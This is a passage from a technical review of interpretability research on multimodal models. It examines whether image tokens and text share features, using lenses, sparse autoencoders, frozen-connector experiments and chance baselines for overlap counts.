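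| Emotions | 5 | 30–60% | almost none |
| Celebrations | 6 | 25–30% | almost none |
| Objects | 10 | 25% | 25–40% |
| Cities | 5 | 25% | up to 15% |
| Famous people, nationalities, tasks such as translating | 25 | almost none | almost none |

Only the animals still score well without the hint. The high figure for seasons is less impressive because a blind guess among four would be right a quarter of the time. Wybitul and colleagues consider lucky guesses negligible for most other categories, which have dozens of possible answers. But lucky guesses may be a little more common than they assume, since GPT-5 probably favours a few common answers when a picture is unclear. Scoring each picture against the wrong target, such as the octopus picture against "giraffe", would have measured this effect directly.

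Many of the pictures contained words that named or described the concept, and the successes with objects and cities often depended on those words. This is still a link between images and text, but it is the same link a model needs to read a sign. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many pictures depended on words in this way.

At layers 15 and 20, recognition dropped to nearly zero in almost every category, and it recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30. A second experiment suggests why. The researchers compared the concept vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In the early and late layers, each vector was closer to its own fruit. From about layer 15 to layer 22, both vectors were closer to the noise than to either fruit. But when the researchers compared each vector with the single best-matching patch in a photograph, instead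 of the average of all the patches, the right fruit was the closer match at every layer. The middle layers therefore did contain the information, but averaging had hidden it. The drop also seems specific to Gemma, because the animal pictures made with another model, InternVL 3 8B, stayed recognisable throughout.

A failed picture proves nothing, because the search may have got stuck, the constraints that keep pictures natural may have ruled out the right one, or the average may have cancelled the relevant signal. For this reason, Wybitul and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound.

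The successes provide limited evidence about connectors. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the vision encoder stayed frozen, but that the language models learned from a mix of images and text during pre-training. Pictures of octopuses could therefore have shaped Gemma's vector for "octopus", so all three explanations remain open. Wybitul and colleagues stress that nobody explicitly trained Gemma to align images with text, but the same is true of LLaVA. Repeating the experiment on a model with a frozen, text-only language model would be more informative about imposed alignment. Runs with an untrained connector or a random target vector would also help, but Wybitul and colleagues report neither.

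### Why "early" and "late" can both be right

Neo and colleagues found that image tokens come to resemble words late in the model, and Venhoff and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from sparse autoencoders trained on text. But Krojer and colleagues and Wybitul and colleagues found that image tokens resemble words from the start. Most of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured.

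Suppose a model's vectors have five numbers. The first two mark whether a vector comes from an image or from text, the next two stand for dog and cat, and the fifth is the direction the output matrix uses for the word "dog". Early in the model we might have:

- photograph of a dog: (10, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- photograph of a cat: (10, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- "dog" in a sentence: (0, 10, 1, 0, 0)
- "cat" in a sentence: (0, 10, 0, 1, 0)

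The dog photograph has a cosine of 1/101 with "dog" and 0 with "cat", so a search for the nearest text vector by cosine gives the right answer. The dog photograph is √2 (about 1.4) from the cat photograph and √200 (about 14) from the word "dog", so any clustering method would put the two photographs together and the two words somewhere else. The logit lens would return nothing useful until a later layer wrote something into the fifth position. A researcher could therefore truthfully report early alignment using the nearest-text search, no alignment using clustering, or late alignment using the logit lens.

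In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) fitted 8,192 clusters to the internal vectors at each of several layers in real models. They called a cluster mixed if neither images nor text made up 80% of its members. LLaVA-1.5 had no mixed clusters at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29, so mixing again appeared mostly in the late layers. Qwen3-VL had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. Kachko and colleagues connect the early peak with the extra image vectors that Qwen3-VL receives in its first few layers.

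Kachko and colleagues also tested how well the vectors could match inputs from 1,000 ImageNet classes across formats, such as a photograph with its class name. In several tests at middle layers, matching by ordinary cosine similarity was correct only 0.4% to 0.7% of the time, not far above the 0.1% expected by chance. When they instead compared the same vectors by their position within the clusters, the rate was above 27%.

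Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) also read image tokens from the very first layer, in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The researchers identified the heads a model relies on to transcribe printed words, about a tenth of the total. When they forced these heads to attend to a bird's wing instead of lettering, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". They then summed the heads' weights into a single matrix and applied it to an image token before the usual logit lens. This made image tokens readable at the input, where the plain logit lens returned mostly noise.

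Feucht and colleagues include better controls than most work of this kind. They compared pictures that contain an object with random pictures that do not, and their lens separated the two almost perfectly. They also built the matrix from randomly chosen heads for comparison. On a test of locating objects with Qwen3-VL-8B, the transcription heads had an average precision of 0.407, the random heads 0.302, and the plain logit lens 0.374. Their lens also beat LatentLens by 40.5 percentage points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, so that model's low LatentLens score was partly a failure of LatentLens itself.

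This finding differs from a nearest-neighbour match. It shows that a matrix can translate image tokens into words, but an image token could be easy to translate without resembling text. The matrix also comes from a model whose training included reading text in images.

| Study | Model | What it compares | Where the match appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Image tokens and output words | Strongest around layer 26 of 33 |
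| Kachko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | Membership of the same clusters | Absent at layer 8, strongest at 29 |
| Kachko and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Membership of the same clusters | Strongest at layer 9 |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Averaged image tokens and a word | Layers 1 to 10, weaker at 25 and 30 |
| Krojer and colleagues | 15 models | Image tokens and words in context | From the input on |
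| Feucht and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Image tokens, after translation, and output words | From the input on |

The five-number example is also a reason for some caution about the Mid-Layer Leap. If all the text vectors at layer 8 share a large component that image tokens happen to have too, the nearest matches will come from layer 8 whatever the picture shows. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign that a few extreme dimensions were dominating the cosine, but a shared component can be spread over many dimensions. Such a component could not explain why the matched words fit the image, because every word at that layer would have it. The evidence that image tokens match fitting words is therefore stronger than the evidence about which layer those words belong to.

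### What training contributes to the resemblance

The most useful evidence about the source of the resemblance is in an appendix, for which Krojer and colleagues retrained one of their models, OLMo-7B with CLIP, under different conditions. The last column shows how many of an image token's five closest matches, on average, were the same as in the original model.

| Condition | Interpretable image tokens | Matches in common |
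| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 72.3% | |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 of 5 |
| Single matrix as connector | 72.1% | 2.1 of 5 |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% | 1.8 of 5 |
| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 of 5 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0 of 5 |

In the last condition, the model was trained only to say whether a named object was in the top or bottom half of the picture, not to write captions. The encoder, the frozen language model and the type of connector stayed the same. The image tokens no longer matched words for what they showed, and those that still counted as interpretable matched the same few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Yet the task involves finding the object, so if the model learned it, information about objects must have reached the language model in some other form. A connector evidently puts a dog patch near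 the word "dog" when training rewards describing the picture, and compatible structures in the two networks are not enough by themselves.

Imposed alignment predicts this. It is also consistent with reusing a text concept, because a connector could route images to existing concepts only when doing so helps with the task. Learned abstraction can't be the explanation in any of the nine models that Krojer and colleagues built, because the language models in them stayed frozen.

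The single-matrix result is the best evidence here for some common structure. A matrix can rotate and stretch the space of image vectors but not bend it, so the vectors for different patches must already have been arranged to suit the text vectors. But Krojer and colleagues ran this test only with CLIP, which learned from captions, and that training could have produced the arrangement. Their DINOv2 models all used the more flexible three-layer connector. Connecting DINOv2 to a frozen language model with a single matrix would be a stronger test than either result alone.

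Image tokens resembled text slightly more when the language model was unfrozen. If they had looked like text only because the frozen weights could accept nothing else, the resemblance should have weakened once those weights could adapt. The model was still learning to write captions, though, so this result doesn't separate the effect of training it to describe pictures from that of any natural fit between images and text.

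The closest baseline to an untrained connector is a copy that Krojer and colleagues saved after 100 of the 12,000 training steps. GPT-5 accepted about 12% of its image tokens. By step 1,000 the rate was 67% in the first two layers and 17% in the later ones, and by step 6,000 it was about 75% in all layers. So most of the resemblance appears during training, starting where image tokens enter the language model. But 12% may be too low a baseline for judging the final score, because the model that answered "top" or "bottom" reached 38% with words that would suit almost any photograph.

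Krojer and colleagues do not report two easy controls that would show how much of the 68% is specific to the picture. The first is to give the judge the words from one picture with a patch from another. The second is to look up random vectors with the same lengths as real image tokens. Krojer and colleagues also did not run the shuffled-caption control.

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have also not shown that these matches affect what a model does. Feucht and colleagues come closer to showing this. They got Qwen3-VL-2B to describe an ant as an iPod by changing image tokens within the part of the space that the transcription heads read. This makes it hard to dismiss such readings as accidental, at least in Qwen3-VL, but its language model had trained on images.

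When the language model is frozen, training on captioning can teach a small connector to place image tokens near text about the same things, even if the encoder was never trained on language. This fits reuse of a text concept somewhat better than the weakest version of imposed alignment, in which the connector only finds directions that make the right word more likely. Such directions should show up in the logit lens from the start, and in these models they mostly don't. But the training captions averaged 167 words and described their pictures in detail, so they probably covered most of what appeared in the test pictures, and none of these studies withheld a concept from the connector's training.

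## Counting shared features with sparse autoencoders

A lens compares a whole image token with the vectors for words, whereas a sparse autoencoder breaks the token into features, so researchers can count how many also respond to text. Published results range from almost no shared features to a large majority. Much of that range comes from how the researchers built the dictionary of features and what they counted.

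### Text features that respond to pictures

In the best-known result, Templeton and colleagues ran pictures through Claude 3 Sonnet and looked at which features became active in dictionaries trained only on text. Features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure responded to matching pictures. A feature for software backdoors responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. This response is harder to explain by a shared name, because a hidden camera and a software backdoor have little in common except the idea of secret access. But the feature also responded to advertisements for keyloggers, which probably contained words the model could read.

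These examples are demonstrations: Templeton and colleagues picked the first four features because they were easy to interpret, and they don't report what share of all features respond to pictures. To measure how well each of the four fitted its label, they had another model rate about 1,000 activating examples, but those examples were all text.

They also had to filter the results for pictures, because some features were strongly active for many pictures regardless of content. For a picture of the bridge, they removed every feature that was also active for a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two features for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. An overlap count without this filter will include any unspecific features that also respond to text.

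The cause of the overlap in Claude remains unclear because Anthropic has not disclosed how images enter the model or which weights changed when it learned to use them. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text, but that doesn't rule out a role for image training, because they fitted the dictionary to the finished model. If training on images had helped form the bridge feature, the dictionary could still have found that feature from its responses to text.

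Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried the same thing on a model whose construction is public, a small LLaVA built on Google's Gemma-2B. They used an existing dictionary of 16,384 features, fitted to the original Gemma-2B, and 100 pictures from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard image collection. After discarding features that appeared in more than 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures, they listed the most common ones for each class. The numbers in brackets show how many of a class's 100 pictures had the feature.

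| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | Recipes and server deployment (30) | A book title (25) | Underwater animals (88) | Ocean fauna (77) |
| Skyscraper | Property listings and offices (11) | Magnification and inspection (32) | Buildings (68) | Buildings (87) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Weather (24) | Aerial activities (62) | Celestial glory (92), cloud computing (89) |

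By the middle layers most of the labels fit. The exception is a photograph of a cloud that activates a feature labelled "cloud computing", although the two share only a word. One would expect this kind of mistake if the connector had learned to produce whatever makes the word "cloud" more likely, which is the weaker form of imposed alignment. The label may be too narrow, since a feature for the word "cloud" in general could get it if most of its text examples were about computing. Even then, the feature would follow the word and not the thing. An easy test would be to try other words with two meanings, for example by checking whether photographs of bats in flight activate features for baseball.

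Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on these text features, and it came close to the accuracy of the model's own vision encoder. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier can use any feature that responds consistently to a kind of image, even if the feature's meaning in text doesn't match the image. For example, the feature for recipes and server deployment would help the classifier recognise dolphins if it responded consistently to them.

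A text-only dictionary is also limited to describing a picture in text features. Every working entry responds to some text, so every feature that a picture activates counts as shared, and a purely visual feature can't show up. Suppose the residual stream in the earlier toy example, with its dog, grass and car features, has a third number that carries only visual detail, and the image token is (2, 0.4, 3). The dog feature still has an activation of 1.5 and the others are still at 0. But the reconstruction is (1.5, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.16 + 9 = 9.41, out of a total squared length of 13.16. The only active feature is a shared one, yet the reconstruction misses 72% of the token's squared length. A count of shared features therefore needs to be reported with the reconstruction error, which Venhoff and colleagues measured in a frozen Gemma model.

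### Overlap counts in LLaVA

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for features shared by text and images in LLaVA-1.5, class by class. They trained an SAE on activations from a middle layer as the model captioned ImageNet photographs. For text, they asked a question such as "What is a clock?" without a picture. For images, they showed the model a photograph of a clock and asked for a description that did not name it. They compared the top 1% of features from each and found a large overlap for nearly every class they examined. They call this a qualitative observation and give neither a figure for the overlap nor a chance baseline.

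A more basic problem is that Olson and colleagues took the "image" features from LLaVA's written response, not from the image tokens. By that point the model has already turned the picture into words, perhaps "a round white face with two hands", so the comparison is between two texts about clocks. A model with no shared features at its image tokens could produce the same overlap, as long as it could describe a clock. Feeding the model its own description without the picture would show how much of the overlap comes from the words.

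*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on image and text tokens together, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, of which about five were active on an average token. For 25 randomly chosen features at each layer, people described the text that activated the feature and the images that activated it. A feature counted as multimodal if they judged that the two descriptions matched.

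The share of multimodal features rose with depth. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the model represents images and text quite separately at first and increasingly together in deeper layers. Single neurons showed the same trend, so the SAE alone did not create it, and it agrees with the late mixing of clusters that Kachko and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5. The sample is small, however. If half of the 25 features at a layer are multimodal, the standard error is

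√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points, and for the difference between two such layers it is 14 points. The overall trend could be solid, but smaller differences between neighbouring layers mean little.

The model may also have little use for the image tokens at those depths. When Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at some layer after the twelfth, the model's descriptions stayed about as coherent as before. Coherent descriptions can still be inaccurate, but this suggests that the model had already copied most of what it needed to the text positions. Much of the increase in sharing would then come after the model has largely finished using the image tokens.

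Rajaram and colleagues' dictionaries reconstructed image tokens well enough that benchmark scores fell only slightly when the reconstructions replaced the originals. Accuracy dropped to near chance when reconstructions replaced the text tokens too. The researchers attribute this drop to the training data, which was mainly captions, whereas the benchmarks asked multiple-choice questions. The "text features" in these dictionaries are therefore features of captions, the kind of text most likely to share features with images.

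### One concept, two entries

A joint dictionary can contain purely visual features, which fixes the main fault of a text-only one. But it may also give one concept two entries, one for images and one for text. Most of the evidence on this comes from CLIP-type models, which are simpler than LLaVA because they have no connector and no language model that writes answers. They turn a picture into one vector and a caption into another, and are explicitly trained to make the vectors of matching pairs similar. One would therefore expect shared features to be most obvious in these models.

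Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained joint dictionaries on three such models and on AIMv2, which learned by prediction instead of matching. They gave every feature a modality score:

(average activation on images) / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A score near 1 means that only images activate the feature, a score near 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both do equally. Most features in all four models scored close to 0 or 1. A feature that responded to dogs in pictures and to cars in text could score 0.5, so that score alone is weak evidence that a feature represents the same concept in both.

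Part of this separation comes from the cut-off that makes an SAE sparse. The dictionaries that Papadimitriou and colleagues used keep only the few strongest features active and set the rest to zero. Suppose the "giraffe" direction scores 0.30 on a caption about a giraffe and 0.25 on a photograph of one, and a feature needs 0.28 to stay active. The feature would then count as text-only, although its direction fits the photograph almost as well. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many directions like this, which were active for one kind of input but poor at telling images and text apart.

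The other reason for the separation is that the two directions may really differ. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on images and another on captions for each of four CLIP-type models. They then paired image features with text features that tended to be active for the same image-caption pairs. An image feature and a text feature that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58. Even in pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, the directions were typically some distance apart.

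Some of that distance could be noise, because two SAEs don't learn identical directions even from the same data. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on one model, using different random seeds, the average similarity of matched features was 0.16. For the 512 most active features, which carried about 99% of all activation, the average was 0.92. The distance between two SAEs trained on captions alone would be a good baseline for judging the distance between images and captions.

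Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove, for an idealised and very sparse case, that a joint dictionary with room for every direction reconstructs such pairs best by giving the image direction and the text direction separate entries. Sharing one entry would make the reconstruction worse without reducing the number of active features, since each input activates only one either way. In the same case, if the dictionary is too small, directions at a small angle to each other share entries, even if they belong to different concepts. The image directions for dogs and wolves, for example, could merge before the image and text directions for dogs do. So the number of shared features depends on the size of the dictionary, and a smaller dictionary doesn't reliably merge the image and text directions for the same concept.

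The number of image and text features also depends on the data used to train the dictionaries. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the mix from five images per text to five texts per image. The dictionaries learned more image features from the image-heavy mixes and more text features from the text-heavy ones, but the most active features hardly changed.

### When the dictionary is rewarded for agreement

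Some researchers consider the split a fault and train the dictionary to avoid it. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, start from what they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. It states that if a concept is truly shared, the average of its squared activation should be the same for images as for text. To favour such features, they add a term to the SAE's loss that rewards an image and its caption for activating the same entries:

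L = L(SAE) − β · (average over pairs of **z**(image) · **z**(caption))

Here **z** is the list of feature activations, scaled to length 1, and β sets the strength of the reward.

They trained dictionaries with and without this term on six CLIP-type models. Adding the term hardly changed reconstruction, and explained variance fell by at most 0.022. They also divided the image-caption alignment carried by shared features by the alignment carried by single-modality features, and this ratio rose in every model. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe the rise as more than an order of magnitude, but this is true only of the smaller CLIP model, where the ratio went from 0.33 to 4.23. In the other five, it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

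Because the term rewards joint activation and the ratio measures it, the reward might create the shared features it appears to find. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for this on artificial data whose true features they knew. When the image and text versions of a concept had different directions, the two kinds of SAE recovered the features equally well, so the reward did not appear to invent shared ones. When the directions were identical, the ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of activity with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the SAE trained with the reward. In the real models, removing single-modality features reduced retrieval performance less when the rewarded SAE identified them than when an ordinary SAE did.

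These checks are reassuring for a weak reward. With a strong one, Lee, Kwon and colleagues show that merging is inevitable. Take one concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of c. Once the weight on a reward of this type exceeds

2(1 − c) / (1 + c)

the best dictionary replaces both directions with a single one halfway between them, and loses a fraction (1 − c)/2 of the squared activation. For the baseball pair, with c = 0.58, the threshold is 0.53 and the loss is 21%. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a β of around 0.0001, but they scaled the activations differently, so the two numbers aren't comparable. Their rule for choosing β was to take the largest value that kept the loss of explained variance below 0.05. That puts a limit on the damage to reconstruction, but within the limit it favours as much sharing as possible.

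Lee, Kwon and colleagues also compared several dictionaries for the same CLIP model, all with the same total number of parameters. They used only the feature activations to find the right caption for a picture, which works only if the picture and its caption activate the same entries. The "group-sparse" penalty in the table is smaller when a picture and its caption activate one shared entry than when they activate two separate ones.

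| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.090 | 6.1% |
| Joint, with Dhimoïla and colleagues' term | 0.091 | 4.7% |
| Joint, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% |
| Separate | 0.089 | 0.0% |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0% |

The last two rows contain the same features and differ only in their numbering. In the last row, the researchers gave each text feature the number of the image feature it was most often active with. This renumbering takes the CLIP model from having no shared features to having more usable ones than any of the joint dictionaries could find. The researchers matched the features on one collection of captioned images and tested them on another, so the result isn't simply due to fitting the test pairs.

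The result also depends on whether a study counts features or weights them by activation. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that nearly all activation belonged to single-modality features. Dhimoïla and colleagues, using their modified dictionaries, found that most features were shared, but that a few single-modality features were far more active than the rest. These findings conflict less than they seem to. If 90 shared features have an energy of 1 each and 10 single-modality features have an energy of 50 each, 90% of the features are shared, but they account for only about 15% of the energy.

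These results don't carry over directly to LLaVA, whose usual training doesn't compare image tokens with captions inside the language model. But if a joint dictionary can split one concept into separate image and text features even in models trained to match pictures with captions, then finding separate features in LLaVA's early layers is weak evidence that the model itself represents the concept separately for images and text.

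### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two sets of features will overlap a little even if they have nothing to do with each other. If one set has a features and the other has b, both drawn at random from a dictionary of N, each feature in the first set has a probability of b/N of being in the second. The expected overlap is therefore

a × b / N

In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the top 1% for images and the top 1% for text each contain 328 features. The overlap expected by chance is 328 × 328 / 32,768, which is about 3.3 features, or 1% of each set. An overlap of ten or more would occur by chance in only about two of every thousand comparisons, so almost any visible overlap looks impressive against this baseline.

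But features are not equally likely to be active. Suppose that 200 of them are near the top for every input, perhaps because they respond to the format of the prompt or to the start of a sentence. They would fill 200 of the 328 places in both the image's set and the text's set. The other 128 places in each set would overlap by about 128 × 128 / 32,568 = 0.5 features by chance. A photograph of a clock and a paragraph about teapots would therefore be expected to share about 200.5 top features, or 61% of each set.

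More generally, let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is in the image set and qᵢ the probability that it is in the text set. If the content has no effect, the expected overlap is

Σ pᵢqᵢ = ab/N + N · cov(p, q)

where a and b are now average set sizes and cov is the covariance across features. The simple formula is right only when this covariance is zero. Features that are common in both images and text make it positive and inflate the overlap. Features that are common in only one of them can push it below the simple estimate.

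Dead features, which are never active, have a similar effect. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65% of the 34 million features were dead, which leaves about 12 million. For two sets of 300 features, the overlap expected by chance is 0.003 features with the full dictionary and 0.008 with the live part. Either way, even one shared feature would be unlikely to arise by chance if all live features were equally common. The main risk in Claude therefore comes from the unspecific features that Templeton and colleagues had to filter out.

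Pooling over many tokens also raises the baseline. With five active features per token, 576 image tokens could activate up to 2,880 different features, and 200 text tokens up to 1,000. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, sets of those sizes would share about 88 by chance.

### Controls for a credible count

The simplest way to control for all of these effects is to repeat the comparison with mismatched photographs. A researcher would measure the overlap between text about clocks and photographs of clocks, then between the same text and photographs of teapots, and report the difference. Features that are active for everything appear in both measurements and cancel out. Adding photographs of wristwatches would show whether the remaining overlap is specific to clocks or extends to other things that tell the time. The researcher should take the image features from image tokens and pool both image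 and text features over a fixed number of positions.

When people judge whether a feature's images and texts match, some cases should secretly pair one feature's images with another's texts. Otherwise there is no way to know how readily the judges see a connection.

The count should also hold up across several random seeds and dictionary sizes and more than one mix of images and text, with results given both by number of features and by energy. If a feature seems to respond only to images or only to text, its activation before the cut-off will show whether it narrowly missed responding to the other. If the training rewards agreement, the researcher should train a second dictionary on images paired with the wrong captions. Any shared features it finds beyond those an ordinary dictionary finds would come from the reward.

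A count that passes all these tests still doesn't show where the sharing came from, because all three explanations predict some sharing. To find the source, researchers could combine the count with the shuffled-caption control and with concepts held back from the connector's training. If the language model is frozen, they can use the same text-only dictionary for every connector, so any difference in the count must come from what the connector learned.

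## Experiments that freeze the encoder and the language model

When researchers train only the connector, every feature in the language model still comes from text. This rules out learned abstraction in the language model as an explanation for shared features. The remaining explanations are imposed alignment and reuse of a text concept.

It is still unclear which part of the system supplies the concept. The encoder may already give dog patches vectors that set them apart from everything else, so the connector only has to map them to the right place. A connector with more than one layer could do some of this separation itself. Or the image tokens may carry information about fur and snouts, which the language model's layers then combine into the concept of a dog. All three may be partly true, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which matters most, in one case from almost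 the same measurement.

### What the encoder has to supply

Most of this work is based on LiMBeR, which Merullo, Castricato and colleagues built in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) to test whether vision models and language models organise concepts in similar ways. They reasoned that if the two are similar enough, a single linear layer should be able to connect them. They used captions to train such a layer between each of several frozen image encoders and GPT-J, a frozen text-only model with 6 billion parameters.

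The encoders differed in how much language their training used. BEIT learned by filling in hidden parts of images, with no labels or captions. NF-ResNet learned to sort photographs into named categories, and CLIP learned from full captions. Merullo and colleagues also tested an untrained NF-ResNet and a copy of BEIT with extra training on category labels. The last column of the table shows the share of captions that named the right animal in photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

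| Encoder | Language in its training | CIDEr on NoCaps | CIDEr on COCO | Animals named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | none | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | none | 18.9 | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | category labels | 28.5 | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT, extra training | category labels | 45.3 | 51.0 | |
| CLIP | captions | 43.9 | 54.9 | 59% |

The untrained encoder is an important control because its output still depends on the picture. GPT-J could describe almost nothing from that output, so evidently a linear connector and a capable language model are not enough, and the encoder must organise the image first.

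The algebra of a linear connector points the same way. Suppose that some linear test, with weights **a**, can tell dog patches from cat patches among the image tokens **h** = **Wz**. Then

**a** · **h** = **a** · (**Wz**) = (**W**ᵀ**a**) · **z**

so a linear test with weights **W**ᵀ**a** makes the same distinction among the encoder's own vectors **z**. A linear connector can emphasise some distinctions and drop others, but it cannot make a new one linearly readable. If the image tokens in LiMBeR separate dogs from cats in this way, the encoder had already separated them.

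BEIT's mistakes suggest that it made only broader distinctions. When GPT-J named the wrong animal, its answer was about as close to the right one with BEIT as with the other trained encoders. The score was roughly 0.8 on a scale based on a hierarchy of word meanings. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on visual properties, such as having flippers, but not exact categories. The 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because any two animals are fairly close in such a hierarchy. But simple classifiers trained directly on the encoders' vectors also found less fine detail in BEIT's, which means that much of the detail was missing before the connector.

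The comparison between the two versions of BEIT is the most informative. They have the same architecture, training images and number of image tokens, yet extra training on labels raised the NoCaps score from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. The labels could teach BEIT which visual differences people have words for. They could not have copied the structure of language into it, because the network receives each category label only as a number, with no information about how the meaning of "dog" relates to that of "wolf".

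Language can therefore affect an encoder in two ways. It can make nameable differences more prominent, as labels do, and it can arrange images the way text arranges meanings, as captions might. BEIT's improvement suggests that the first effect accounts for much of CLIP's advantage in captioning, although CLIP also had a different architecture. This would help explain why LatentLens matched image tokens from DINOv2, an image-only encoder, to suitable words even though the resulting captions were poor. A token can be close to a broadly suitable word without carrying the detail needed for the exact one.

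Language has some influence even on an encoder trained without labels. BEIT's training images came from ImageNet, whose makers collected photographs by searching for nouns. Most of the pictures therefore show things that have names, often in the centre of the frame.

The scores also have other limits. NF-ResNet gave GPT-J only 2 image tokens per picture, compared with 144 from CLIP and 196 from BEIT. GPT-J could also sometimes guess objects from context, such as adding a sandcastle to a beach scene because the two often occur together in text. With four worked examples in the prompt, it answered 37.0% of questions about images correctly without any image, 40.3% with CLIP and 31.7% with BEIT. Image tokens that lead to plausible captions can therefore be of little use for other tasks.

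Merullo and colleagues take LiMBeR's success as evidence that text-only and image-only models learn structurally similar concepts. Research on stitching makes this less certain. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image classifiers with a trained layer and found that accuracy could be high even when a late layer of one network fed a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the trained layer finds vectors that work without matching what the receiving network normally gets. LiMBeR similarly feeds the output of a whole encoder into the bottom of the language model. Balogh and Jelasity started each of their trained layers from a direct match between the two representations, and training for accuracy then moved many of those layers away from that match.

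### Evidence for translation inside the language model

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) used LiMBeR's combination of BEIT and GPT-J to study where information from an image is converted into words. BEIT was trained without text and GPT-J without images, so only the connector between them was trained on both.

For 1,000 photographs, they first looked up the five vocabulary items closest to each image token at GPT-J's input and scored how well the words fitted the picture. The scores averaged 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human descriptions. The tokens for a snowboarding photograph, for example, matched "vanilla", "Nelson" and "cement".

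Next they looked for neurons inside GPT-J that turn the image into a word. For each neuron *k* and the first noun *c* in the caption, they computed

gₖ = zₖ · ∂y_c/∂zₖ

Here zₖ is the neuron's input before its nonlinear function, and y_c is the model's score for the noun. The result is large when the neuron's input is large and strongly affects the noun's score. They then applied GPT-J's output matrix to what each neuron adds to the residual stream to find the words the neuron makes more likely. For one neuron in layer 14, these were "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

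Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Switching off the top 6,400, about 1.4% of all such neurons in GPT-J, reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers barely changed it. In all 12 categories that Schwettmann and colleagues tested, the activity of the high-scoring neurons was also more concentrated on the relevant object than that of random neurons. They conclude that translation happens inside the language model.

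This is good evidence that GPT-J uses these neurons to describe pictures, but weaker evidence that the concept forms in them. Even if the connector delivered a complete concept of a horse in an unfamiliar code, GPT-J would need neurons to turn that code into the word "horse", and a search for neurons that make "horse" a more likely output would find them. The method also defines a multimodal neuron by its response to images and the words it promotes. It doesn't test whether the neuron responds when GPT-J reads "horse" in a sentence, as a shared feature in the sense used here must.

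Individual neurons were often less specific than the horse example. For one photograph, the six highest-scoring neurons were one each for kittens and other mammals, birds, aircraft, boats, insects and whales. This fits BEIT's tendency to pass on only broad properties. LiMBeR reports a large gap on COCO, with 22.3 for BEIT and 54.9 for CLIP, although Schwettmann and colleagues describe the BEIT model's captions as comparable to those with CLIP.

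Venhoff and colleagues repeated the basic design in 2025 with CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model with 26 layers. They trained only the linear connector, on LLaVA-1.5's two training sets. Schwettmann and colleagues had looked at neurons, but Venhoff and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on text at every layer of Gemma.

They first measured how well these text dictionaries could rebuild image tokens. For N image tokens **v**ᵢ at layer l, the reconstruction error is

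Eₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖**v**ᵢ − SAEₗ(**v**ᵢ)‖²

They also measured the fraction of the dictionary that was active on an average token,

Sₗ = (1/D) · (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ

where D is the number of features in the dictionary and nᵢ is the number active for token i. If 80 of 16,000 features are active on average, Sₗ is 0.005. A low error alone could come from using a great many features to rebuild a vector that resembles nothing in text, so the two measurements belong together.

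Venhoff and colleagues tested whether the active features matched the picture in 1,000 examples. They removed every feature that was active for more than 5% of the images, or on more than 0.5% of the text behind the feature descriptions, then chose the three most active remaining features across each picture's 256 image tokens. GPT-4o judged whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, the researchers put the same information into words and ran it through Gemma as plain text.

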